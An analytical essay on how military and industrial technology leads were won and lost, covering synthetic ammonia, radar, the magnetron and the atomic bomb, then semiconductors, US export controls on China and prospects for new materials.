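If Ding is right, the discovery would do little for national strength at first, because engineers would have to redesign motors, power grids and much else. If that took as long as it did with electricity, the main gain from a material discovered in 2030 would come around 2070, and a rival that got the material five years late would still have 35 years to catch up. But Ding thinks these delays have shortened somewhat over time.

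Better batteries or magnets would be more like dyes because they would mainly replace existing products in the same uses. The leading-sector theory may predict their effects better, but the size of the industry would limit profits. Cheap fusion power fits neither theory well. Factories and homes could use it without being rebuilt, so the gain, though small, would arrive as quickly as utilities could build the plants.

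Ding expects the United States to lead in adopting AI because, by his count, 159 of its universities can train ordinary AI engineers to a basic standard, compared with 29 in China. Adopting a new material would require production, electrical and materials engineers, and China trains several times as many engineers as the United States every year. By Ding's reasoning, China might gain more than the United States from a new superconductor, even if an American laboratory discovered it.

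## Synthetic nitrogen, radar and the atomic bomb: how military leads were won and lost

A new technology can affect a war much sooner than it affects an economy, but a military lead often brings less than its owner expects. Germany lost the First World War even though it was the only country that could make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen on a large scale throughout the war. Britain won the Battle of Britain in 1940 with radar sets that were in some ways worse than Germany's. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin during that time.

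### Synthetic nitrogen

Chemists need nitric acid to make TNT and most other military explosives. Before 1914 they made most of it from saltpetre, a nitrate mined in the deserts of northern Chile. In 1903 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned that a country cut off from Chile's few harbours would be almost unable to fight, according to Travis's *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort* (2015).

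Air is mostly nitrogen, but its atoms are bound tightly in pairs and rarely react with anything. In 1909 Fritz Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol made ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at about 200 atmospheres and several hundred degrees. Their best catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up) was the rare metal osmium. The chemical company BASF bought about 100 grams of it, probably most of the world's supply. BASF's chemists then ran more than 2,000 tests in 24 small reactors and found that iron with a small additive worked well. Today, AI would probably help most with the search for a catalyst.

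The steel took longer because hydrogen under pressure seeped into the reactor walls and made them brittle, so the tubes burst. In 1911 Carl Bosch, who led the project, added a soft iron lining that hydrogen could pass through harmlessly, and his engineers drilled small holes in the outer wall to let the gas escape. BASF's first works, at Oppau on the Rhine, began production in September 1913. The plant made fertilizer, and BASF did not start turning its ammonia into concentrated nitric acid for explosives until May 1915.

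Germany's lead lasted about eight years. Britain set up a committee in 1916 to copy the process, but its engineers could not build equipment that withstood the pressure, and by the armistice chemists at University College London had made only a small amount of ammonia. The United States began building a plant in Alabama, but it never became fully operational. BASF's patents left out much of what a builder needed to know.

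Output of ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process grew like this:

| Date | Tons of ammonia a day |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1913 | 20 |
| January 1916 | 80 |
| September 1916 | about 165 |
| Early 1917 | up to 250 |
| Late 1918 | 650 |

In 1913 Germany used 222,500 tons of nitrogen in all its forms. Chilean saltpetre supplied 116,000 tons of this and the new synthetic ammonia process only 4,000. At the rate reached in late 1918, a year's output of synthetic ammonia would have contained about 195,000 tons of nitrogen, far more than Germany had ever needed from Chile.

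Most of this growth came too late to explain how Germany kept fighting. The British navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands in December 1914, and after that no saltpetre reached Germany directly from Chile. The German army had captured more than 20,000 tons at Antwerp, but this would supply the explosives industry for only about a month. In 1915 Germany got most of its nitrogen from two older sources. One was ammonia given off when coal was turned into coke or gas. The other was cyanamide, which chemists made by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen and then treated with steam to release ammonia.

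In September 1916 the office of Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the army's new chief, listed Germany's monthly ammonia supply as 8,000 tons from coke ovens, 5,000 from the Haber-Bosch works at Oppau and 4,700 from cyanamide. Haber-Bosch thus provided 28 percent. *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (Travis, 2015) concludes that Germany depended on the process only from April 1917, when a second works near Merseburg began shipping ammonia, and rejects the common claim that Germany would have collapsed within months without Haber. But 28 percent still mattered to an army that was already taking nitrogen from farmers. Germany could have built more cyanamide works instead, but those needed a great deal of electricity, and power shortages were already cutting their output. Haber-Bosch probably lengthened the war, though nobody can say by how much.

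Synthetic nitrogen did not win the war for Germany, partly because it replaced something the Allies could buy. Despite German submarines, the Allies imported about three million tons of Chilean nitrate a year in both 1916 and 1917, and their shells were just as good. Germany also had too little nitrogen for both shells and food. In September 1916 officials estimated that agriculture needed 50,000 tons a year and could have only 30,000. A poor harvest and a hard winter followed, and many Germans lived on turnips. BASF built the Merseburg works in less than a year, but its first train of ammonia left three weeks after the United States had declared war.

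Defeat gave Germany's rivals access to its ammonia plants. In November 1919 BASF agreed to give France technical help, and France agreed not to demolish Oppau. In spring 1919 the British company Brunner, Mond had sent five men to inspect Oppau, but thieves stole their notes and drawings from a locked railway wagon. In 1920 it bought drawings of Merseburg from two Alsatian engineers who said they had worked with the German plants. Brunner, Mond began making ammonia at Billingham, in northern England, in 1923.

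Others designed their own processes. BASF told a French commission, "you would not be able to make it work", but the French engineer Georges Claude soon had a version running at about 1,000 atmospheres. In Italy, Luigi Casale built his first converter from a gun barrel taken from the battleship *Dante Alighieri*, and had a full-scale one working in 1921. He sold licences widely, and the French state plant that finally opened in 1927 used his process. BASF's share of the world's synthetic ammonia fell from 90 percent in 1928 to less than half in 1931. Travis thinks BASF's reluctance to sell licences encouraged inventors to compete with it. By 1929 the world had too much ammonia, and in 1930 producers formed an international cartel (Strotmann, *Nitrogenous Fertilisers in Germany*, 2021).

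Germany kept its skill in high-pressure chemistry after losing its monopoly on the Haber-Bosch process. In the 1920s its engineers used much the same converters to make petrol from coal. Output passed 600,000 tons in 1938 and tripled during the Second World War, giving the air force much of its fuel. Chile lost the most from synthetic nitrogen. Nitrate taxes had provided about half of its government's revenue before 1914, and nitrate exports collapsed after 1928. The slow destabilization that Pruet and colleagues attribute to Haber-Bosch therefore describes the decades after 1918 better than the First World War.

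### Radar in 1940

Radar works by timing the echoes of radio pulses. In the 1930s Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands all worked on it, mostly in secret, and none had a monopoly. The radio and television industries already made the parts, and bombers gave every air force a reason to want it.

Britain's first convincing test of radar came in February 1935, when the physicist Robert Watson-Watt used reflections of a BBC transmitter's signal to detect a bomber about eight miles away. The American navy had tracked an aircraft with radio pulses two months earlier. In 1939 Britain's Chain Home coastal stations used a wavelength of more than ten metres and needed masts about as tall as a thirty-storey building. Germany's Freya sets used a wavelength of about 2.4 metres, were mobile and gave more precise positions. That December they helped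 German fighters destroy about half of a force of 22 British bombers near Wilhelmshaven.

Britain, unlike Germany, had an organization for using radar information. Hugh Dowding, the head of the air force's Fighter Command, designed it. Each coastal station telephoned its readings to a room near London, where staff compared reports from neighbouring stations and worked out a single position for each raid. Because the stations faced out to sea, volunteers of the Observer Corps followed the raiders by eye once they had crossed the coast. Plotters moved markers across large map tables, and a controller told the fighter pilots by radio where to fly. The air force had been rehearsing these interceptions since 1936.

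Britain's lead in organization lasted one to two years. It let most squadrons wait on the ground until they had a target instead of patrolling constantly, because a Chain Home station could often detect a high formation 80 miles away, which gave 24 minutes' warning at 200 miles an hour. Between July and October 1940 Britain lost about 1,000 fighters and Germany about 1,900 aircraft. Radar was only one reason Britain won. British factories were also producing more fighters than Germany's, and German fighters had fuel for only about ten minutes over London. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, also underrated the system. His bombers put the station at Ventnor, on the Isle of Wight, out of action on 12 August, but three days later he questioned whether such attacks were worthwhile, and they mostly stopped.

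The attack on Pearl Harbor showed that radar is of little use without the rest of the warning system. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar set in Hawaii detected a large formation of aircraft more than 130 miles away and telephoned a warning. The officer on duty assumed it was a flight of American bombers and told them not to worry. The Japanese attack began less than an hour later.

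Britain's advantage ended when Germany built its own system to defend against British night raids. Germany began work in 1940, and by 1942 a belt of radar stations guided its night fighters over the Low Countries and Germany. Britain lost about 95 of 795 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg in March 1944. Each side had also discovered that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill the other's radar screens with false echoes. Both waited more than a year to use the foil because they feared the enemy would copy it. Britain first used it over Hamburg in July 1943.

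### The cavity magnetron

Britain did have a technical lead in one component. A radar beam is narrow only if the antenna is much wider than the wavelength:

beam angle in radians ≈ wavelength ÷ antenna width

A 10-centimetre wave from a one-metre dish spreads over about 6 degrees. A 1.5-metre wave would need an antenna 15 metres wide to form as narrow a beam, and no aircraft could carry one. Engineers therefore wanted short waves, but existing valves could not produce them with enough power. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, at the University of Birmingham, tested a new kind of valve, the cavity magnetron. It is a copper block with holes drilled around a central chamber, and electrons whirling past the holes make them resonate, as air blown across a bottle makes a note. Within months an industrial version produced about 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, compared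 with about 10 watts from the best American valves at that wavelength.

Britain and its allies kept the magnetron from Germany for three years, although the idea was not secret. Soviet engineers had built a similar device in 1936–37 and published it in 1940, and Japanese engineers had also made one. Neither country had put it into wide military use by the time Britain did.

Britain gave the invention away because it could not produce enough sets. In September 1940 a mission organized by the scientist Henry Tizard took a magnetron to Washington. James Phinney Baxter, the American government's historian of wartime science, later called it "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". The Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up a laboratory to develop radar using the magnetron. By the end of the war, the laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people and had designed about half of all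 American radar. The transfer strengthened the alliance but probably weakened Britain relative to the United States, whose electronics industry ended the war far ahead.

From early 1943, many aircraft used the new radar to find surfaced submarines at night. German submarines carried receivers that warned them of the older 1.5-metre radar but could not pick up the new wavelength. Germany lost 41 submarines in May 1943 and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes. Code-breaking, more escort ships and longer-range aircraft also contributed, so radar's share of the victory is uncertain.

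The magnetron let bombers map the ground through cloud, but British officers argued for months about whether to fly it over Germany, because explosive charges would not reliably destroy its copper block if a bomber crashed. Germany captured a magnetron in February 1943, when a British bomber carrying one came down near Rotterdam on only the second night of such flights. Engineers from the German company Telefunken rebuilt the set, and by autumn German submarines had receivers that could detect the new radar. But the first German night fighters to carry a radar based on the captured magnetron went into service only in the last months of the war, about two years after the crash and too late to matter.

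### The atomic bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting atoms of uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, while plutonium has to be made in a reactor. The United States spent about $2 billion on its wartime bomb project, most of it on the plants that produced these materials. It tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years and six weeks.

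For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy declassified these figures in 1993:

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Even these figures overstate what the air force could have used at short notice. When a civilian commission took over the programme in January 1947, none of the bombs was fully assembled. Assembling one took about forty men roughly two days. In mid-1948, only about thirty bombers could carry one. The stockpile grew quickly after that, partly because tests that spring had shown how to make more bombs from the same material.

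Hardly anyone knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law on atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that the public could not tell whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". Later outside estimates were too high. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental group, gives 110 for 1948, more than twice the official figure. If Stalin also overestimated the stockpile, it may have deterred him more than its real size justified.

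American officials hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to bargain with. Secretary of State James Byrnes took that hope to a conference in London in September 1945, where the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes won no important concessions. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Soviet control of eastern Europe tightened throughout the American nuclear monopoly, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

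In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. President Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain. None of them could carry an atomic bomb without modification. Stalin may well have known this, since he had a spy, Donald Maclean, in the British embassy in Washington. Western aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, making about 278,000 flights, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

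Historians disagree about how the atomic bomb affected the Berlin crisis. It clearly did not deter the blockade. The airlift itself needed no atomic weapons, but the Soviet air force could have shot down the transport planes and did not. The bomb may have been the reason, or the Soviets may have feared war with the United States even without it.

The bomb was little use for winning smaller concessions, because nobody believed that the United States would destroy Moscow over a railway line. It might not have won a full war quickly either. In May 1949 an American military committee examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe. Some Americans proposed attacking before the Soviet Union had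 a bomb, but Truman never adopted the idea. The monopoly probably helped him most by giving him confidence. He could cut the armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million and still promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend western Europe.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

American officials expected the monopoly to last much longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, said it could last up to twenty years. In July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. Physicists who thought the Soviets would need about five years came closest.

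The Soviet Union drew on spies, an official American publication and its own scientists to build its atomic bomb. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. In June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb later dropped on Nagasaki. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was nearly a copy of it. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the same laboratory, independently passed on information about the design.

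The US government itself published the Smyth Report, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. In it, the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth described which ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium had worked, but not how to build a bomb. The government wanted to tell citizens what it had done and show scientists what they could now discuss. The report also confirmed for Soviet planners which routes were worth funding, and a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies in Russian. An early version mentioned that a by-product had interfered with the plutonium reactors, and censors removed the sentence from the next edition. The Russian translation included it, so somebody in Moscow had compared the two versions and noticed what the Americans had removed.

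Soviet physicists were skilled enough to use the stolen documents. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. In 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, which he took as a sign of secret work. Igor Kurchatov's team started Europe's first reactor in December 1946. Lavrenty Beria, the police chief who oversaw the project, showed the documents to very few people and often had scientists redo the work to check that the Americans had not planted false information.

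Estimates of how much time the spies saved range from about one year to three. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies that they saved two to three years. The best evidence for that range is the bomb that Soviet designers developed themselves and tested in September 1951, which was lighter than the American design and about twice as powerful. They tested a copy of the American design first because they knew that it had worked.

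The argument for a smaller figure is that the project was short of material more than ideas. The Soviet Union had little uranium in 1945. Its troops found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov reportedly said had saved a year, and prisoners and conscripted workers then mined more in central Europe and Central Asia. The first Soviet plutonium-producing reactor started in June 1948 and had made just about enough for one bomb by the following summer. Stolen drawings could not have made the reactor run sooner. They saved time only if Soviet designers would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready, and the 1951 test suggests that they would have, by up to two years.

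Two more years of monopoly would have had some value for Washington. The American stockpile grew from 170 bombs in 1949 to 438 in 1951, and the United States would have been the only nuclear power when the Korean War began. After the Soviet test, it was no longer certain that an atomic war would be one-sided, but the United States was still superior. In 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs, while the Soviet Union had perhaps five and no reliable way to deliver them to the United States.

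### Lead times and gains

The length of a lead does not predict how much the leader will gain from it. Britain needed its air defences to work for only a few months in 1940, and was already fighting when they became useful. The United States held its atomic monopoly in peacetime, when it could do little with a bomb except threaten to use it. In the table, a lead runs from the leader's first working version to the main rival's, except for the magnetron, where both dates are given. For synthetic nitrogen, the rival is whichever country caught up first.

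| Technology | Leader | Lead | What it gained | How rivals caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic nitrogen | Germany | 8 years (1913–1921) | Explosives under blockade, probably a longer war | Own designs, inspections, purchased drawings |
| Radar-based air defence | Britain | 1–2 years (from 1940) | Much of the victory in the air in 1940 | Germany built its own system |
| Cavity magnetron | Britain, then the Allies | 3 years to capture, about 5 to use in night fighters | A large part in defeating German submarines | A crashed bomber |
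| Atomic bomb | United States | 4 years (1945–1949) | Confidence to defend western Europe with few troops, but few concessions | Soviet science and industry, helped by spies and the Smyth Report |

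## Semiconductors: a lead kept for decades

American engineers invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, in 1958 and 1959. In late 2026 the best chips still come from the United States and its allies. The Soviet Union copied American chips for about thirty years without catching up, and China, which has far more money and engineers than the Soviet Union had, remains several years behind. Both were trying to match chips that their makers replaced every two or three years.

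### Why a copy was already out of date

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the industry roughly kept that pace for four decades. The price of being late follows from it:

leader's components per chip ÷ rival's = 2^(years behind ÷ doubling time)

When the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a rival five years behind makes chips with less than a fifth as many components, and a rival ten years behind makes chips with one thirty-second as many. A four-year-old chip has a quarter as many components as a new one, so it takes more silicon and electricity to do the same work. The Soviet bomb of 1949, by contrast, came four years after the American bomb it copied and was just as destructive.

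By the same formula, a lead is worth less when progress slows, and density has improved more slowly since the mid-2010s. If doubling takes five years, a rival five years behind can fit half as many components in the same area.

As with turbine blades, taking a sample apart reveals its structure but not the temperatures, gas mixtures and purities that produced it.

### Suppliers and factories

Chipmakers print circuits with light, and finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths. The shortest in commercial use is extreme ultraviolet (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. A laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and each droplet gives off a flash of EUV light. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers, including the German companies Trumpf, which makes the laser, and Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. ASML also bought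 the American company that developed the light source. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings that go on the silicon, American companies sell most of the design software, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

The lead therefore belongs to a group of countries. Washington can keep a rival from buying the best machines only if the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate.

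Chip factories have become more expensive with each generation, from a few million dollars around 1970 to $20 billion or more for a leading-edge one today. Only a company with an enormous number of customers can afford one. The US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold in 1962, at an average price of $50. By 1968 it was buying only 37 percent, and the average price had fallen to $2.33. Military orders let the industry begin learning to make chips at lower cost, and civilian buyers paid for most of the later progress.

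### The Soviet decision to copy

Texas Instruments began mass-producing six early logic chips in 1962. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) recounts that engineers under Boris Malin at a Soviet research institute set out to copy them. According to the historian Chris Miller, the minister in charge of electronics told Malin to reproduce the American design exactly and gave him three months.

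In the late 1960s Soviet planners also chose to copy whole computers. They picked IBM's System/360 family, announced in 1964, because compatible machines could run its huge stock of existing software. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the fastest Soviet computer of the day, opposed the plan. The Soviet bloc's first compatible machines appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/370. Soviet engineers copied microprocessors too. They began cloning Intel's 8080 in August 1976, two years after its release, according to the unsigned online history *The Fab visualizations*, and had prototypes in 1977 and 1978. Intel released its much more capable 8086 in 1978.

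The Soviet Union also had to get around Western export controls. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, in January 1950 to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. By 1982 it had fifteen members, including Japan. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how Soviet buyers used scientific journals, student exchanges, illegal trade and spies. Some companies violated the controls. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools for milling submarine propellers, and a Norwegian company supplied the computers that controlled them.

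The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead in general-purpose computers at anywhere from three years for internal memory to more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage. By the formula above, a three-year lag in memory corresponds to a factor of about three.

CoCom probably explains only part of the lag. The CIA also blamed feuding ministries, very poor customer support and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. Erik Peinert, a political scientist quoted in Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, points to market size. American chipmakers could sell to most of the world, while Soviet ones had only the communist bloc, and their main customer was the army. A factory with one customer and small orders improves its production slowly, even if it has a perfect copy of the product.

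### What the lead bought

Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft flew more than 800 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam and lost eleven planes without destroying it. In May 1972, fourteen aircraft put it out of use in a single raid, mainly with laser-guided bombs. Texas Instruments made the guidance kits, which used simple electronics to steer an ordinary bomb towards a spot of laser light.

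Later in the 1970s, the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, and his head of research, William Perry, built a strategy on such weapons. The Soviet bloc had about three times as many tanks in Europe as NATO, and Brown and Perry wanted to offset that advantage with electronics instead of more tanks or nuclear weapons. In one project, an aircraft's radar would find tank columns far behind the front and direct missiles that released small homing warheads over them. Soviet generals took this seriously, and in 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, said publicly that such conventional weapons were coming close to nuclear ones in effectiveness.

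NATO never used guided weapons against the Soviet army. The closest test was the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's largely Soviet-equipped army in six weeks. Guided weapons made up only about 8 percent of the tonnage that coalition aircraft dropped. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the coalition's technology worked so well partly because the Iraqis made basic mistakes, such as building poor defensive positions.

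Scholars disagree about how much the chip lead mattered to the end of the Cold War. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline pushed Soviet leaders to retreat, and that isolation from the multinational companies developing new technology made the decline worse. Others, such as Robert English, emphasise the new ideas that Mikhail Gorbachev and his advisers brought to power. The timing is a problem for the view that chips were the main cause, because the lead was already wide in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons and gained allies in Africa and Asia. Guided bombs also could not have disarmed a state with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. More plausibly, the lead made it very expensive for the Soviet Union to keep its conventional forces competitive when its economy had almost stopped growing.

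### Japan's challenge

The strongest challenge to American chipmakers in the 1980s came from Japan, a US ally. Japanese companies borrowed cheaply, built large factories and made memory chips that failed less often than American ones. By the late 1980s they made most of the world's memory chips and sold about half of all chips. Intel gave up making memory in 1985. The US government pressed Japan into a trade agreement in 1986 and helped fund a research consortium of American chipmakers the next year.

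Japan dominated a leading sector but did not overtake the United States, which suggests that such dominance is not enough to raise a state to first place. In the roundtable on his book by Drezner and colleagues, Jeffrey Ding argues that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which led to the productivity boom of the 1990s. Japan made excellent electronics, but its service industries changed much less.

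David Kang thinks Japan was too small to match the United States. He compares 130 million Japanese with 350 million Americans, which overstates the gap, since the United States had about 250 million people in 1990. Even so, Japan would have needed twice as much output per person to equal the American economy. Kang also blames complacency and the failure to carry out economic reforms. Japan's economy grew only 0.97 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. At 3 percent, it would have been worth about $11 trillion in 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion.

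Ding replies that the challenge was real, because Japan's GDP per person peaked at around 85 percent of America's and its total GDP at 71 percent. Those two figures can't come from the same measure, because with half of America's population and 85 percent of its output per person, Japan would have had a little over 40 percent of its GDP. The 71 percent figure probably reflects the very strong yen of the mid-1990s, so Kang has the better argument on size, but Ding's account better explains why American growth sped up.

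Japan then lost its lead as well. Samsung of South Korea became the largest memory maker in the early 1990s, and Japan's share of world chip sales has since fallen below a tenth. The lead moved between friendly countries, and no others could take it.

### American controls since 2022

CoCom closed in 1994, and for a generation China could buy most chips and chipmaking machines. The United States cut off Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, in 2020. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) shows the broader controls starting in August 2022 with software for designing the next type of transistor. That October, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories. The Netherlands had never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 it and Japan also restricted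 some older tools. In December 2024 the United States added to its controls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data to AI processors.

Policy has since gone back and forth. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful but no longer leading AI chip, in return for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out a case-by-case review of such sales. A separate rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Washington suspended it during the trade truce, and China has paused its new rare-earth controls,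 so each side is holding back a restriction on something the other can't easily replace. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the American suspension until 10 January 2027, the day China's pause ends.

In November 2026 the administration moved against Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre serving such companies above a computing power threshold equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers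 there might pass them on.

### What Chinese companies can make

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses deep ultraviolet light, whose 193-nanometre wavelength is too long to print its finest lines directly. Instead, SMIC prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides, then removes the lines and keeps the coatings, which gives twice as many lines. Repeating the process gives four times the original number. Each extra step adds cost and a chance of misalignment.

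*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. The chip had 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6 process, which dates from 2020. But it was much less efficient than its rivals. Apple's low-power processor core was 20 percent faster than Huawei's fastest core and drew 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's, so it did more than five times as much work per unit of energy.

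The research group Epoch AI has compared Nvidia's AI chips with Huawei's, most of which SMIC now makes. The last row of the table comes from *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

| | China | Foreign leader |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million (SMIC N+3) | 224 million (TSMC N3P) |
| Peak speed of an AI chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations a second | 2 (Huawei Ascend 950) | 13.5 (Nvidia B300) |
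| AI chips produced in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) |
| Their combined computing power, in H100 chips | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Immersion lithography machines a year | 5 (target) | 130 (ASML) |

Immersion lithography machines, which print through a film of water, are the best that use deep ultraviolet light.

Yield, the share of chips that work, helps explain the gap in AI chips. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so yield is roughly e^(−defects per unit area × chip area). If a factory leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of chips measuring 6.65 square centimetres would work, and about 45 percent of those measuring 4. Those are the sizes of the pieces of silicon in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 AI chips, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to raise yield. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects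 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that they are well below TSMC's at a comparable process, and that a Huawei AI chip takes about eight months to make and package.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's advanced output at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Even so, Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe a queue of designers waiting for capacity.

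### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

Huawei's history is the best evidence that export controls slowed China's progress in chipmaking. In 2020 the company was among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. After losing access, it had no advanced phone chip of its own until 2023. Its best phone chip in 2025 was made on SMIC's newest process, which is still significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*.

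Memory is a tighter limit on AI chips. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. It estimates that about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips this year will use Chinese-made stacks, and that about half the total will use slower, ordinary memory. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory in 2030, Huawei's output that year would be 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

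There is also good evidence that the controls helped China's own suppliers. Chinese chip designers that can't use TSMC have to use SMIC, whose factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). In the third quarter, China accounted for 90.8 percent of SMIC's sales (Ma, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, 2026). Chinese makers of etching and deposition machines have grown large, and the government has told SMIC to license its advanced processes to another Chinese chipmaker. The Soviet industry never had a civilian market like this one. Huawei has announced 100 million shipments of products with its Kirin chips, counting only products sold since 2023 (Yicai Global, *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*).

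In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing immersion lithography machines. A month earlier, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a forecasting group had expected commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s. Five machines a year is hardly commercial scale, so the forecast could still turn out right. EUV is further off. A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt light source, compared with several hundred watts in ASML's machines, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the source three to five years from mass production.

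China was already pursuing independence in chips before the controls, having set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. The controls gave Chinese suppliers customers who would once have bought from foreign ones. As a result, China probably has fewer and worse AI chips in the 2020s than it would otherwise have had, but it may need fewer foreign machines in the 2030s.

### What a new material would need

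For a lead in energy or materials to last like this one, the product would have to keep improving fast. Battery makers might raise the energy stored per kilogram by 5 percent a year, which would give a company five years ahead a 28 percent advantage. When chips were improving fastest, the same lead gave a more than fivefold advantage. A room-temperature superconductor would have even less room to improve in its most important property, the temperature at which it works, since nobody would pay extra for a wire that also worked at 100 °C. Its makers could still raise the current it carries and cut its price, but a rival whose wire was five years behind could build much the same motors.

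Electricity is a worse candidate for a lasting lead. A kilowatt-hour from an outdated fusion plant runs a factory as well as one from the newest plant. Once a rival had built its first generation of plants, the leader would gain little from its third generation except some savings.

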